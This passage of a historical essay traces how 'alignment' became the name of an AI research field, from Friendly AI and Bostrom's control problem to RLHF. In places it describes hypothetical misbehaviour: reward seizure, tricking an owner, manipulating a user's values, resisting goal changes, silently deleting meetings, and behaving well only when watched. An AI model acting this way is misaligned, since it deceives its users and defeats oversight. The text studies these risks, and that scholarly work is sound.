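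In 2004 Yudkowsky turned to what the right goals might be. He imagined a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky used the term, is for box B. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

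If the user asks for a clear Friday without knowing that a colleague has already bought his train ticket, the machine should work out what she would say if she knew. That is reasonable when she lacks only one fact. Working out what she would want if she were more the person she wished to be is much harder, because she might have left the job altogether, and nobody could check the machine's answer by asking her as she is now. Yudkowsky had described what the machine should try to do, but he left open how to build one that would try to do it.

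### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey proposed a more formal approach in "Learning What to Value" (2011). He argued against relying on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward signal, because a capable machine might get hold of the signal without doing what its designers meant. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, he suggested giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, with a probability for each that depends on what the agent has experienced so far. Let *h* be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

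$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The inner sum computes a history's value by averaging over the utility functions that might be right, and the outer sum averages those values over the histories that might follow the action.

Suppose the calendar assistant is considering two utility functions. One counts only hours, so cancelling everything is worth 8 and moving internal meetings is worth 5. The other also counts commitments, so cancelling everything is worth −2 and moving internal meetings is worth 4. If the assistant gives the second function a probability of *p*, the expected utility is 8 − 10*p* for cancelling everything and 5 − *p* for moving internal meetings. Moving them is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/3, so the assistant can choose to keep the client meetings even when it thinks the user probably cares only about hours.

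This kind of agent can also have a reason to ask. With *p* at 0.3, its best guess is to cancel everything, which it expects to be worth 5. If it asks the user first, it will cancel everything in the 70 per cent of cases where that is right and move internal meetings in the rest, for an average of

$$0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8$$

It should therefore ask unless the question's burden on the user exceeds 1.8. Clark treated clarifying questions as an ordinary part of conversation. Here, the need for one follows from uncertainty about someone's values.

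The calculation depends on how the functions are scaled. Multiplying a function's values by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents. But if the assistant multiplies the function that counts commitments by ten, it will move internal meetings whenever *p* is above 1/21. Dewey's formula works only if the functions share a scale, and the user's choices under certainty cannot determine that scale.

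The agent also needs to know what counts as evidence of value. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide for an online group that was reading Bostrom's book, illustrates this with an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might end up with the goal of hearing the word, so tricking its owner into saying it would count as success. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so a trick would only make the evidence less reliable. One reader objected that no machine could tell the difference, because the owner's word is what makes an action a positive example. The reply was that the word makes the action a training example but doesn't make it friendly. This answer works if the machine already treats the word as a report about something other than the word itself, which somebody would have to design it to do.

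### Hibbard on learning values safely

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard cited Dewey's argument against reinforcement learning and looked to machine translation for a way to specify human values accurately. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), he pointed out that translation programs based on linguists' rules had done worse than programs that learned from large samples of language. People are also bad at writing down their values, so he suggested that machines might learn those statistically too. The idea he took from translation was learning from examples, which is unrelated to the alignment of words.

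Hibbard saw that a machine needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but needs to know those values already to be safe when it is powerful. He proposed first building a machine that could only observe people and report a model of them. A second machine, which could act, would use the model to predict how each person would rate different futures. It would aim for a high average rating, with extra weight on the people who were worst off.

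The second machine could easily cheat by changing what its user values. If the calendar assistant persuaded her that nothing matters except an empty calendar, she would be delighted with every Friday from then on. To prevent this, Hibbard proposed that the machine judge future Fridays by the values she has now. Suppose she would rate the empty Friday at 0.9 after the persuasion but rates that future at 0.3 today. The machine counts only the 0.3, so it gains nothing by changing her mind. Hibbard also fixed the list of people to be counted, because the machine might otherwise create people who were easier to please.

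### Bostrom on control and value-loading

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought much of this work together. Bostrom distinguished two principal-agent problems in building a machine far more intelligent than people. The first arises between a project's sponsors and its developers, and ordinary management can deal with it. The *second principal-agent problem*, which he also called the *control problem*, arises between the project and the machine. He thought it would require new techniques.

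One of the older techniques is to offer incentives. Bostrom considered rewarding the machine for cooperation, as an employer rewards a manager, but this works only as long as people control the reward. A machine that could overpower them could simply take it. He regarded such limits on what a machine can do as temporary, and thought that people would eventually have to shape what it wants. This is the value-loading problem, and *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, summarises several of the eight methods that Bostrom considered for solving it:

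| Method | How it would work | Bostrom's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Programmers write the values in code. | This might work for simple values, such as a wish to have little effect on the world, but human values are too complex. |
| Evolutionary selection | Programmers breed digital agents and keep those that pass a test. | Agents may pass without having the intended values, and the process could create minds that suffer. |
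| Reinforcement learning | The machine learns to maximise a reward signal. | A capable machine may seize the signal. |
| Value accretion | The machine picks up values from experience, as people do. | The human tendency to pick up particular values may be hard to copy. |
| Motivational scaffolding | The machine has simple goals until it can represent better ones, which programmers then install. | The machine may resist the change, and its concepts may be unreadable. |
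| Value learning | The machine infers the values from evidence. | Programmers must specify formally what the evidence is about. |
| Emulation modulation | Programmers copy a human brain in software and adjust its motives. | The adjustments may be too imprecise, and the experiments may be unethical. |
| Institution design | Many artificial agents supervise one another. | Copied brains may be easier to control than other machines in some ways and harder in others. |

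Bostrom's doubts about explicit representation resemble Shapiro and Shachter's point about the missing common frame. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness has to define happiness in terms the programming language provides, which are only mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Shapiro could avoid this problem for motorway driving by choosing a few surrogates, such as the time before a collision, but nobody has such a list for the whole of human life.

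The problem is worse because a machine may at first be too simple to understand human values, and by the time it understands them, it may be capable enough to prevent anyone from changing its goals. Shapiro's proof does not cover this danger, because it assumes that designers can set the agent's reward however they like and that the agent will not change it.

Value learning avoids some of these difficulties, since the machine can start with a fixed aim and improve its understanding of what the aim requires. But its programmers still have to specify the right aim. *Superintelligence 21* describes several ways to do this, including two that are far from working designs. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" would have the machine adopt whatever AIs elsewhere in the universe value, in the hope that those AIs had turned out well. Paul Christiano suggested using the values a simulated person would report, given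 enormous computing power and time to reflect.

Christiano also described an alternative to loading values. An *approval-directed* agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest rating. If Arthur played chess, he would make the moves that Hugh thought good, even where better ones existed. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected approval to be easier to define than a goal and mistakes to do less harm. An approval-directed calendar assistant would have no goal of freeing hours, and would cancel a client's meeting only if it expected the user to approve on reflection. It would still have to predict her judgement correctly, so it could also make a mistake about the client with a guest address.

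### Contact between the two literatures

Shapiro's work and the work on Friendly AI addressed much the same problem at the same time, but the evidence suggests little contact between them. Shapiro and Gervasio's 2003 reference list doesn't include Yudkowsky. It doesn't include any economists either, though, so a reference list may reveal little about where an idea came from. Hibbard's 2012 list of earlier writing on the ethical design of AI includes Bostrom and Yudkowsky but not Shapiro. Shapiro's work would have been useful to Hibbard, who complained that much of this writing was not mathematical and that a 2005 symposium on machine ethics had almost ignored machines that learn. Three years before that symposium, Shapiro had published a mathematical result about learning machines through the society that held it.

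These two lists are a small sample, and a single citation elsewhere could show that someone in one group had read the other's work. Without one, economics is a better explanation for what Shapiro and Bostrom have in common, since both referred to the principal-agent problem by name. The Berkeley computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell later combined that term with alignment in the title of his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In 2026, LaCroix analysed value alignment as a problem of delegation, a comparison Shapiro and Shachter had made 24 years earlier.

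## How alignment became the name of the field

Shapiro and Shachter used the term "value alignment" in 2002, but few researchers noticed. For the next twelve years, people who worried about powerful machines mostly used other terms, such as Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" and Bostrom's "control problem". In the autumn of 2014, Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky helped found, began to write about alignment within a few weeks of each other.

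### The documents of 2014

Russell used the word in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had complained in *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that the idea of artificial intelligence adds "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. The website Edge published Lanier's talk on 14 November and invited comments. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reprinted much of Russell's reply. Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions, as judged by a utility function that a designer has written. He warned that this function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly simple machines that work around people.

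Russell also explained why a small omission can do great harm. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the calendar assistant can free *F* hours on Friday only by moving meetings to Thursday evening, which costs the user *T* = *F* hours of her evening. There are eight hours of meetings, and the assistant's objective is *F* alone, so it moves all eight and she works until one in the morning. Suppose the result is really worth

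$$F - \frac{T^2}{8}$$

to her. She would do best with four hours moved, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The assistant's choice is worth 8 − 8 = 0, the same as leaving her calendar alone.

The publication date of Russell's reply is uncertain. Readers were discussing it before the end of November, and one regretted that it had come much later than the other comments. By 8 December it had reached Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Russell advised and which reported on it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

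MIRI changed its vocabulary in the same weeks. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later went back to the drafts of its research agenda and found "Friendly AI" as of 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Earlier drafts had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", but that month MIRI made the word the name of its goal. Its staff were also reading the Edge conversation. On 18 November, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) answered several of the participants.

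The finished agenda came out on 23 December, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The surviving copy cites papers dated 2015, so it may differ slightly from the December text, but a web archive had captured the definition by 3 January.

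Only one of the agenda's six research topics was how a machine could learn what to value. Another was how to build machines that let people correct their mistakes, and the other four concerned machines that reliably pursue whatever goal they have. Soares and Fallenstein called a design of this kind "alignable". They illustrated the need for such designs with an experiment in which a program had to evolve an electronic oscillator. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts the designers thought relevant would not have revealed this solution.

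Even a simple goal can be hard to give to a machine. Soares and Fallenstein imagined rating a system by how much diamond it produces. Its designers can define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, but if the machine comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, it will have to find the atoms in that description. Shapiro and Shachter's user and machine had a similar difficulty because they lacked a common frame. Soares and Fallenstein also thought it was not enough for a system to seem to behave well. They wanted a theory that explained why people could trust it, much as a theory of search came before good chess programs.

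### Who proposed the word

Bensinger gives the fullest account of the change. He recalls that Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "the Friendly AI problem" and that neither liked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both then began to use it in public. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook had already discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

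Bensinger wrote this version after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, then asked Nate Soares to look at it. Soares replied that on a skim it did not quite match his own recollections, though it might be better than nothing. His doubt matters because he had co-written the agenda, but Bensinger does not report which part Soares doubted. Most of the account describes how people's meanings of the word diverged over the years, which is easier to misremember than a single suggestion.

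Russell seems to remember it differently. Another writer reports asking him at a public event, and says that Russell denied coining the name of the problem. This account is second-hand, and the exact question is unknown. It also need not contradict Bensinger, since someone who suggests a word in conversation may well have picked it up elsewhere. Russell could have heard it from MIRI, whose staff already used it in passing, or read it in a paper such as Shapiro and Shachter's. Nobody reports that he had read them, but if he took the word from such a paper, the AI term would come from economics through him.

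In another chronology, Bensinger took the word from Russell's published reply. The reply would then have to have appeared by 20 November, within six days of Lanier's talk, which is possible but fits badly with the reader's complaint that the reply came so late. A private conversation explains the dates better, so Russell probably suggested the name. MIRI probably accepted it easily because it had been using the verb in its own drafts.

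The New York Times' *If 'All Models Are Wrong'* (2021) traces the phrase "alignment problem" to economics, where it described incentives that fail to match people's goals. The idea is certainly older in economics, and Eisenhardt wrote of "coaligning" preferences in 1989. But none of the people who recall the events of 2014 mentions finding the word in economics.

MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's "value alignment" because, Bensinger explains, his colleagues did not want people to mistake the problem of learning values for the whole problem. Bensinger himself also objects that "value alignment" can suggest that people and machines both have values and that somebody has to bring the two sets together. Clark and Pask would have found that reading natural, but Bensinger found it confusing because in everyday speech "values" are associated with humans more than "goals" or "preferences" are.

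Paul Christiano remembers that the name was meant to evoke pointing an AI in a direction. Yudkowsky used the same image when he compared an AI to a rocket that someone has to aim once it is built. Christiano is a more reliable source on what happened later, however, because he kept using "AI control" until 2017. That year, in an email thread with about a dozen people, Bensinger suggested using "AI alignment" for Bostrom's control problem, then clarified that he meant Bostrom's second principal-agent problem, the one between a project and its machine. Christiano agreed, though he later thought he might have misunderstood him. The thread connects the term to economics through Bostrom, but it took place three years after MIRI had adopted the term.

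### Three meanings

The people who had agreed on the term "alignment" soon found that they meant different things by it. According to Bensinger, MIRI had always cared about getting good outcomes from powerful machines by whatever technical means worked, including limiting what a machine can do or confining it to a closed system. Russell thought of alignment as giving machines good objectives. Christiano's April 2018 definition required only that a machine try to do what its operator wants.

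Suppose the calendar assistant still counts only empty hours, but it proposes changes instead of making them. The user accepts the ones she likes and rejects any that would upset a client. Her Fridays go well, so the arrangement meets the standard Bensinger attributes to MIRI. It fails Russell's test because the assistant has a bad objective, and Christiano's because the assistant is trying to empty her calendar whether or not she wants that. It also fails MIRI's own 2014 definition, because an assistant that counts hours does not pursue beneficial goals. The agenda's chapter on correcting mistakes supports Bensinger's broader reading, but the agenda's definition does not, and this may be part of what troubled Soares.

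An assistant can be aligned by Christiano's definition without producing the good result the others hoped for. In his own example, an assistant believes that its operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, when he really prefers oranges. Christiano called this assistant aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. He applied the same reasoning to an aligned assistant that accidentally builds an unaligned one. An obedient assistant can also do harm without making a mistake. If its user tells it to send a rival the wrong time for the rival's job interview, it meets Christiano's definition by doing so. Russell, who wrote in 2014 of the values of the human race, could hardly call that a good objective.

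Russell's idea of a good objective was less rigid than his critics supposed. In slides on MIRI's website, he proposed a robot that is uncertain about what people want and learns more by watching what they do, rather than one with a fixed objective. Such a robot has a reason to let someone switch it off. If an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the robot's user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, always going ahead is worth 2 on average, but letting her stop the action when it would hurt her is worth 6. In a contribution to Edge, he argued that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values long before anyone built a superintelligence. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes his reply to the charge that alignment means installing one universal set of values in machines. He said he knew of nobody working on alignment who believed in such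 a set.

Christiano's usage changed more than anyone's. In November 2016, his *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* used "value alignment" for understanding how to build systems that share human preferences, and "control" for getting a system to attempt the right thing. By 2018 he was calling the second "alignment". At some point he also wrote *AI alignment topics*, a note for people seeking funding, which defined alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". That definition is nearly as broad as MIRI's.

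Christiano preferred the narrow definition partly because, if alignment means whatever makes AI turn out well, almost any research could count, including work to make a machine better at politics so that it does not start a war by accident. He also wrote in 2018 that the broad definition includes many less urgent problems, though he later regretted this remark because he did not think a definition should settle which research matters most. In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, he treated alignment as one part of a larger project of making AI go well.

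Wei Dai argued online with Christiano about the definition. He feared that people who read "alignment is the urgent problem" would conclude that other important problems could wait. For example, a machine that tries to help its user might give her moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, and leave her with worse values. By Christiano's definition, this machine is aligned and merely lacks competence. Dai also pointed out that MIRI had used "alignment" first, and in a broader sense.

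Christiano has the better argument about clarity. A term that covers every way in which AI could turn out well does little to help researchers divide up their work. But his definition is also imprecise, as he admitted, because nobody knows exactly what it means for a machine to "try". He warned against assuming that a machine wants whatever its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who had more children, yet few people try to have as many as possible. The usual compromise has been to call his version "intent alignment" and leave "alignment" without a fixed meaning.

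### From a research agenda to a book title

In April 2015, within months of Russell's using the phrase "provably aligned", Quanta Magazine (2015) asked him what he meant by it. MIRI meanwhile introduced the shorter form to machine learning researchers. In their July 2016 agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas and two approaches to "aligning advanced ML systems". Researchers could specify objectives better, or they could design systems that avoid large side effects even when the objective is "imperfectly aligned". An alignment effort might therefore succeed even if the system's objective was badly aligned. Bensinger notes that "aligned" was by then shorthand for aligned with the operators' interests. MIRI's agenda two years earlier had referred to human interests.

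A broader group endorsed the phrase "value alignment" in January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, had invited researchers and company leaders to agree on principles for AI. Under one of the 23 Asilomar principles, headed "Value Alignment", highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that people can be sure will stay in line with human values. Unlike Christiano's definition, the principle covers behaviour as well as goals, and it refers to human values without mentioning an operator.

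In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started a newsletter about alignment research. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and criticise one another's work, followed in July. That November, Jan Leike and colleagues, mostly at Google's AI company DeepMind, published a paper on what they called the agent alignment problem, or how to create agents that behave as their users intend. Their proposed solution relied on a reward model, as RLHF does, so the paper linked the word "alignment" to this method four years before InstructGPT.

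Wikipedia's editors changed a heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. That October, the writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers. *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) describes the book as covering both ethical and existential risks of letting machine learning systems make decisions. Christian has said that philosophers such as Bostrom revived the concern before computer scientists such as Russell took it up. In an interview on The {Closed} Session, he placed the growth of AI safety and alignment in the second half of the 2010s.

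Russell probably gave the field its name, but he came to prefer "provably beneficial AI". The subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, refers to "the Problem of Control", Bostrom's term, which Bensinger remembers Russell disliking five years earlier.

### A stage of training

For most of these writers, alignment was a property that a future machine would have or lack. At OpenAI it also became something that engineers do to a model. Christiano, who had co-written the 2017 paper on RLHF, eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview with him (Filan 2021).

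The InstructGPT paper of 2022, which Christiano and Leike co-wrote with others, completed this change. It aimed to make a model act in accordance with its user's intentions, and cited the DeepMind paper for that idea. In this case, the citation and a shared author are clear evidence that the idea came from the earlier paper.

OpenAI's researchers made InstructGPT by taking GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, training it on answers that people had written, and then applying RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. This result persuaded many developers that the method worked. The training also made models worse at some standard language tests. The researchers called the method an alignment procedure and the loss an "alignment tax".

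Engineers now commonly divide chatbot training into *pretraining*, in which the model learns to continue text, and a later stage that many of them call alignment. An "aligned model" can then mean simply one that has completed this later stage. Suppose a developer trains the calendar assistant on thousands of comparisons between possible replies, and it learns to answer "Clear my Friday" politely and confidently. It is aligned in this sense even if it then deletes five meetings without telling anyone. Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 that seeming to meet the challenge would not be enough, and a rater who sees only the reply can judge how the assistant seems but not what it does to the calendar.

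The InstructGPT paper was more careful than many who borrowed its vocabulary. It described its models as aligned to the preferences of a particular group, which included hired workers and OpenAI's own researchers. It did not claim that this group was the right source of preferences for everyone, or that the method would work for machines more capable than people. The term spread more easily than these reservations. Some researchers who worry about catastrophe have since complained that colleagues use "alignment" for making a model more knowledgeable or better at satisfying customers, and have tried to replace it with terms such as "AI existential safety".

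### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent conferences use the word more broadly than either MIRI or OpenAI did. The AAAI-26 call for papers, which Language Log reprinted, lists value alignment as only one of eight topics in its alignment track. The others include defending systems against malicious users, explaining how models work, governing AI so that people share the benefits fairly, controlling superintelligence, and involving the people AI affects in choosing its values. A computer security specialist and a political theorist could both submit papers on alignment without sharing a method or a definition. Christiano had objected to a definition this broad because it would include all useful work in AI ethics, and the AAAI-26 track does include much of that work.

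Some readers of the call did not accept its assumptions. One objected that the people who deploy AI systems need aligning more than the systems do. Another, who works in technology, remembered raising a concern with a manager, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you." The manager meant only that they agreed. The industry that trains aligned models still uses the word in this everyday sense, which requires two parties with views of their own.

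An AI company could also test for alignment before releasing a model, and hold back any model that does not reliably stay within the scope its operator has authorised. Such a test is much closer to Christiano's meaning than to Russell's, because it compares what the model does with what its operator has permitted and does not measure whether the operator's aims are good. But Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, and the test measures only its conduct, so a calendar assistant that kept to its permissions only while it expected someone to check would pass.

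## Why the technical meaning prevailed, and whether older ideas were hidden

Russell, MIRI and Christiano disagreed about what alignment requires, but they all thought the machine should adapt to people. None of them meant that people and machines should work out a standard together, as Clark's tangram players did. Histories and sociologies of AI suggest five compatible reasons for this one-way meaning. Some explain how it arose, and others explain why it lasted.

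### An agent with a given objective

Jha and colleagues connect the fear of an AI takeover to what Russell has called the standard view of intelligence. On this view, an intelligent machine brings about some target state of affairs, which researchers usually call its goal or objective. A designer must then supply the objective and build a machine that is good at achieving it. If the machine is very good at achieving its objective and the result is still terrible, the objective must be wrong. Russell's 2014 warning about a badly aligned utility function follows this reasoning.

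*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes work on value alignment for focusing too narrowly on the objective or reward function and often leaving "values" undefined. The textbook model helps explain both habits. A utility function can assign any numbers to outcomes, so a researcher can prove theorems about it without saying what a value is. Shapiro's proof, for example, works for whatever utility the user has.

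But a model of agents that maximise something does not rule out coordination, since Lewis built his theory of convention on one. The difference is that Lewis had two choosers. In the textbook problem, a machine picks the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*). In Lewis's problem, one party picks *a*, the other picks *b*, and each gets a payoff that depends on both:

$$\max_a\, u(a, b) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_b\, u(a, b)$$

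The best word for the user to say depends on how her calendar assistant will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how she uses the word. AI researchers knew the mathematics of this mutual dependence well. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others described a person and a robot as partners in a game with a shared payoff that only the person knows at first. Even in that game, the person's values stay fixed while the robot learns them. The textbook model therefore explains why researchers looked for the fault in the objective, but not why they treated the human side as fixed.

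### Pointing at a fixed target

Jha and colleagues note that in ordinary speech, saying that one thing is aligned with another means that they agree. Agreement is mutual. In AI, however, one side is the standard and the other has to meet it. This fits the image of aiming that Christiano and Yudkowsky both used, because an archer who misses adjusts her aim while the target stays fixed.

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) also applies this image to people. It defines alignment as how faithfully an entity's behaviour follows an intended goal, and human alignment as adherence to ethical, societal or institutional principles. This definition does not cover people who settle on a principle as they go along.

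Beer finds similar thinking in OpenAI's work on collective alignment, which is based on the assumption that developers can find out what AI ought to do and then adjust their models to match. He doubts that they can, and quotes Simmel's remark that trying to derive what people ought to do from the mere fact that they ought to do something is like trying to infer from a musical key which melodies are possible in it. Beer also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who thinks that the hard part of alignment is not technical but the old political question of what the rules should be and who decides. Agüera y Arcas disagrees with many engineers about which part is hard, but like them he separates deciding what AI should do from making AI do it.

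The image of a target may be more a result of the technical meaning than its cause, because anyone who already thinks of a machine as having an objective will naturally talk about aim. These examples also date from 2025, so they show that the image is current but can't show that it influenced anyone in 2014. People can also use the word without thinking of a target. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, concludes that value alignment is iterative and two-way.

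### The break with cybernetics

In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, later explained that he had invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cyberneticians were wrong to concentrate on analog feedback, and he wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

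On this explanation, AI researchers stopped reading cyberneticians and so lost the idea of a system and its surroundings adjusting to each other. McCarthy's review gives it some support. He reported that Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, had known Wiener personally but disagreed with his ideas and so was not influenced by him. McCarthy also distinguished the two groups on technical grounds, saying that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not seen programming computers, as opposed to building machines, as the key to AI.

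McCarthy wrote this more than thirty years after the event, in a mostly hostile review of a book about AI by philosophers and social scientists. He was annoyed with a historian who had written about Dartmouth, apparently without interviewing the participants or looking for documents from the time. He may have exaggerated the founders' independence. But he was describing his own motives, and he probably didn't invent the wish to avoid arguing with a famous man, since it doesn't flatter him.

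AI did not break completely with cybernetics. *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online history, calls the workshop a reaction against cybernetics, but it also reports that the cyberneticians Ashby and McCulloch attended, as did Wiener's collaborator Bigelow. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* holds that researchers were pursuing statistical methods and neural networks alongside other approaches from the start. Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher, goes further in a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*. He writes that Wiener's programme of statistics, pattern recognition and control theory has come to dominate the field under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". If he is right, the break of 1955 cannot explain why the developers of language models neglect mutual adjustment.

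People who worried about powerful machines had an even closer connection to earlier ideas. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the culture of AI safety to cybernetics and to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology.

Ideas about conversation also had supporters at the centre of AI. McCarthy gave Licklider much of the credit for the American military's early funding of AI, and Licklider later wrote with Taylor that people communicate by comparing their models. Winograd was well known for an AI program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks before he and Flores drew on Maturana's work. AI researchers in the 1980s could therefore have learned about coordination from someone in their own field.

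### A small field that needed a name

People who want grants, students and colleagues need a name for their work, and in a small field a few people can choose it. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events, contains only nine from 2005 to 2013, six of which concern foundations and strategy. The field was clearly tiny, though the paper warns that its counts reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

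Open Philanthropy, the field's first big donor, gave $1.19 million to technical AI safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI. Russell and MIRI had already adopted the new name by 2015, so these grants can't explain their choice. The grants may have helped the name spread, because applicants have a reason to describe their work in words that a funder recognises.

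*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the people around these organisations as an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It studies the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a university society, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading papers on the community's forums. She would probably learn what "alignment" means from the same people who advised her on her career.

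*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that a field's boundaries also affect whom outsiders treat as an expert on it. If alignment is a problem about objectives, a linguist who studies conversation is not an obvious person to consult.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community whose funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings and sometimes live together. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of models reinvent existing methods. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

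Participants defend these habits mainly by saying they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet strangers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the criticism more seriously and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and make their claims verifiable, so that outsiders can challenge even a close-knit group.

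McCarthy had faced a similar charge in 1988, when a historian wrote of an AI "establishment". He replied that the pioneers had met early, formed research groups that kept contributing, and become authorities. "It's hard to see how it could have been otherwise," he added. He had a point, since new fields usually begin with a few people who know one another.

Researchers who want to move quickly have a good reason not to wait three months for a reviewer, but that is a poor reason to skip a paper from 1986. Insularity can explain how the name became settled so quickly, but it explains less well why the name had this meaning, since an equally close group of linguists would presumably have given it a different one. Russell, who probably suggested the name, was also a professor with a standard textbook and many outside contacts.

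### What fits a training signal

After 2017, RLHF gave engineers a practical reason to keep the technical meaning. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) observes that RLHF involves people as a source of training signals, not as the subject of research. Engineers can use a judgement that one reply is better than another directly in training, but they have to convert anything else people say into that form or leave it out.

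Suppose 100 users compare two replies to "Clear my Friday". Reply A cancels everything, and reply B first asks whether anyone is travelling. Sixty users have not thought about travellers and choose A. The other forty have just remembered a colleague on a train and choose B. If the developer records only the request, the replies and the choices, the scores that best fit the data satisfy

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{60}{40} \approx 0.41$$

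The reward model therefore scores A higher, although everyone who had thought about travellers chose B. The developer could record what each user knew, or remind the sixty users about travellers and ask them again. Either would take more work than collecting another hundred choices.

Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers, who described this kind of pressure. One said a computational study cost less than $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 study of people working with AI but could not carry it out after losing a grant. A technical researcher said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", though their own work had assumed that a definition already existed.

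They also surveyed 93 researchers, who rated how useful methods with and without human participants would be for studying four risks. The study's statistical model estimates that, for a serious present risk, researchers on the social side of the field rated methods with human participants 0.74 points higher than methods without them, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. For a serious but future risk, such as human extinction, the difference among technical researchers falls to 0.09, or almost nothing. The people who named the field were worried about risks of that kind. But the survey is indirect evidence, because it asked about research with people in general and not about theories of conversation.

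Commercial interests probably reinforced the habit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes the complaint that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". A company can sell a model that follows instructions better more easily than it can sell a finding that its users had not decided what they wanted.

Training practice helps to explain why the technical meaning survived when thousands of engineers with no interest in MIRI's arguments began to use the word. It came too late to explain the choice of the word in 2014, since little in MIRI's first agenda depended on human ratings. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, find that researchers now often treat alignment as a formal property to verify and use standard tests in place of moral criteria.

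### Whether anyone hid the older ideas

None of these explanations requires anybody to have hidden anything. Hristova and colleagues nevertheless call the Soviet work on language "occluded", and a critic could say the same of coordination in general. The claim would rest on three premises:

1. Concepts of coordination existed before AI researchers began to speak of alignment.
2. These concepts bore on the problem that AI researchers were trying to solve.
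3. AI researchers displaced or ignored the concepts, and did not simply fail to come across them.

Publication dates show that the concepts existed. Lewis published in 1969, Pask published in the 1970s, and Pickering and Garrod used the word "alignment" itself in 2004.

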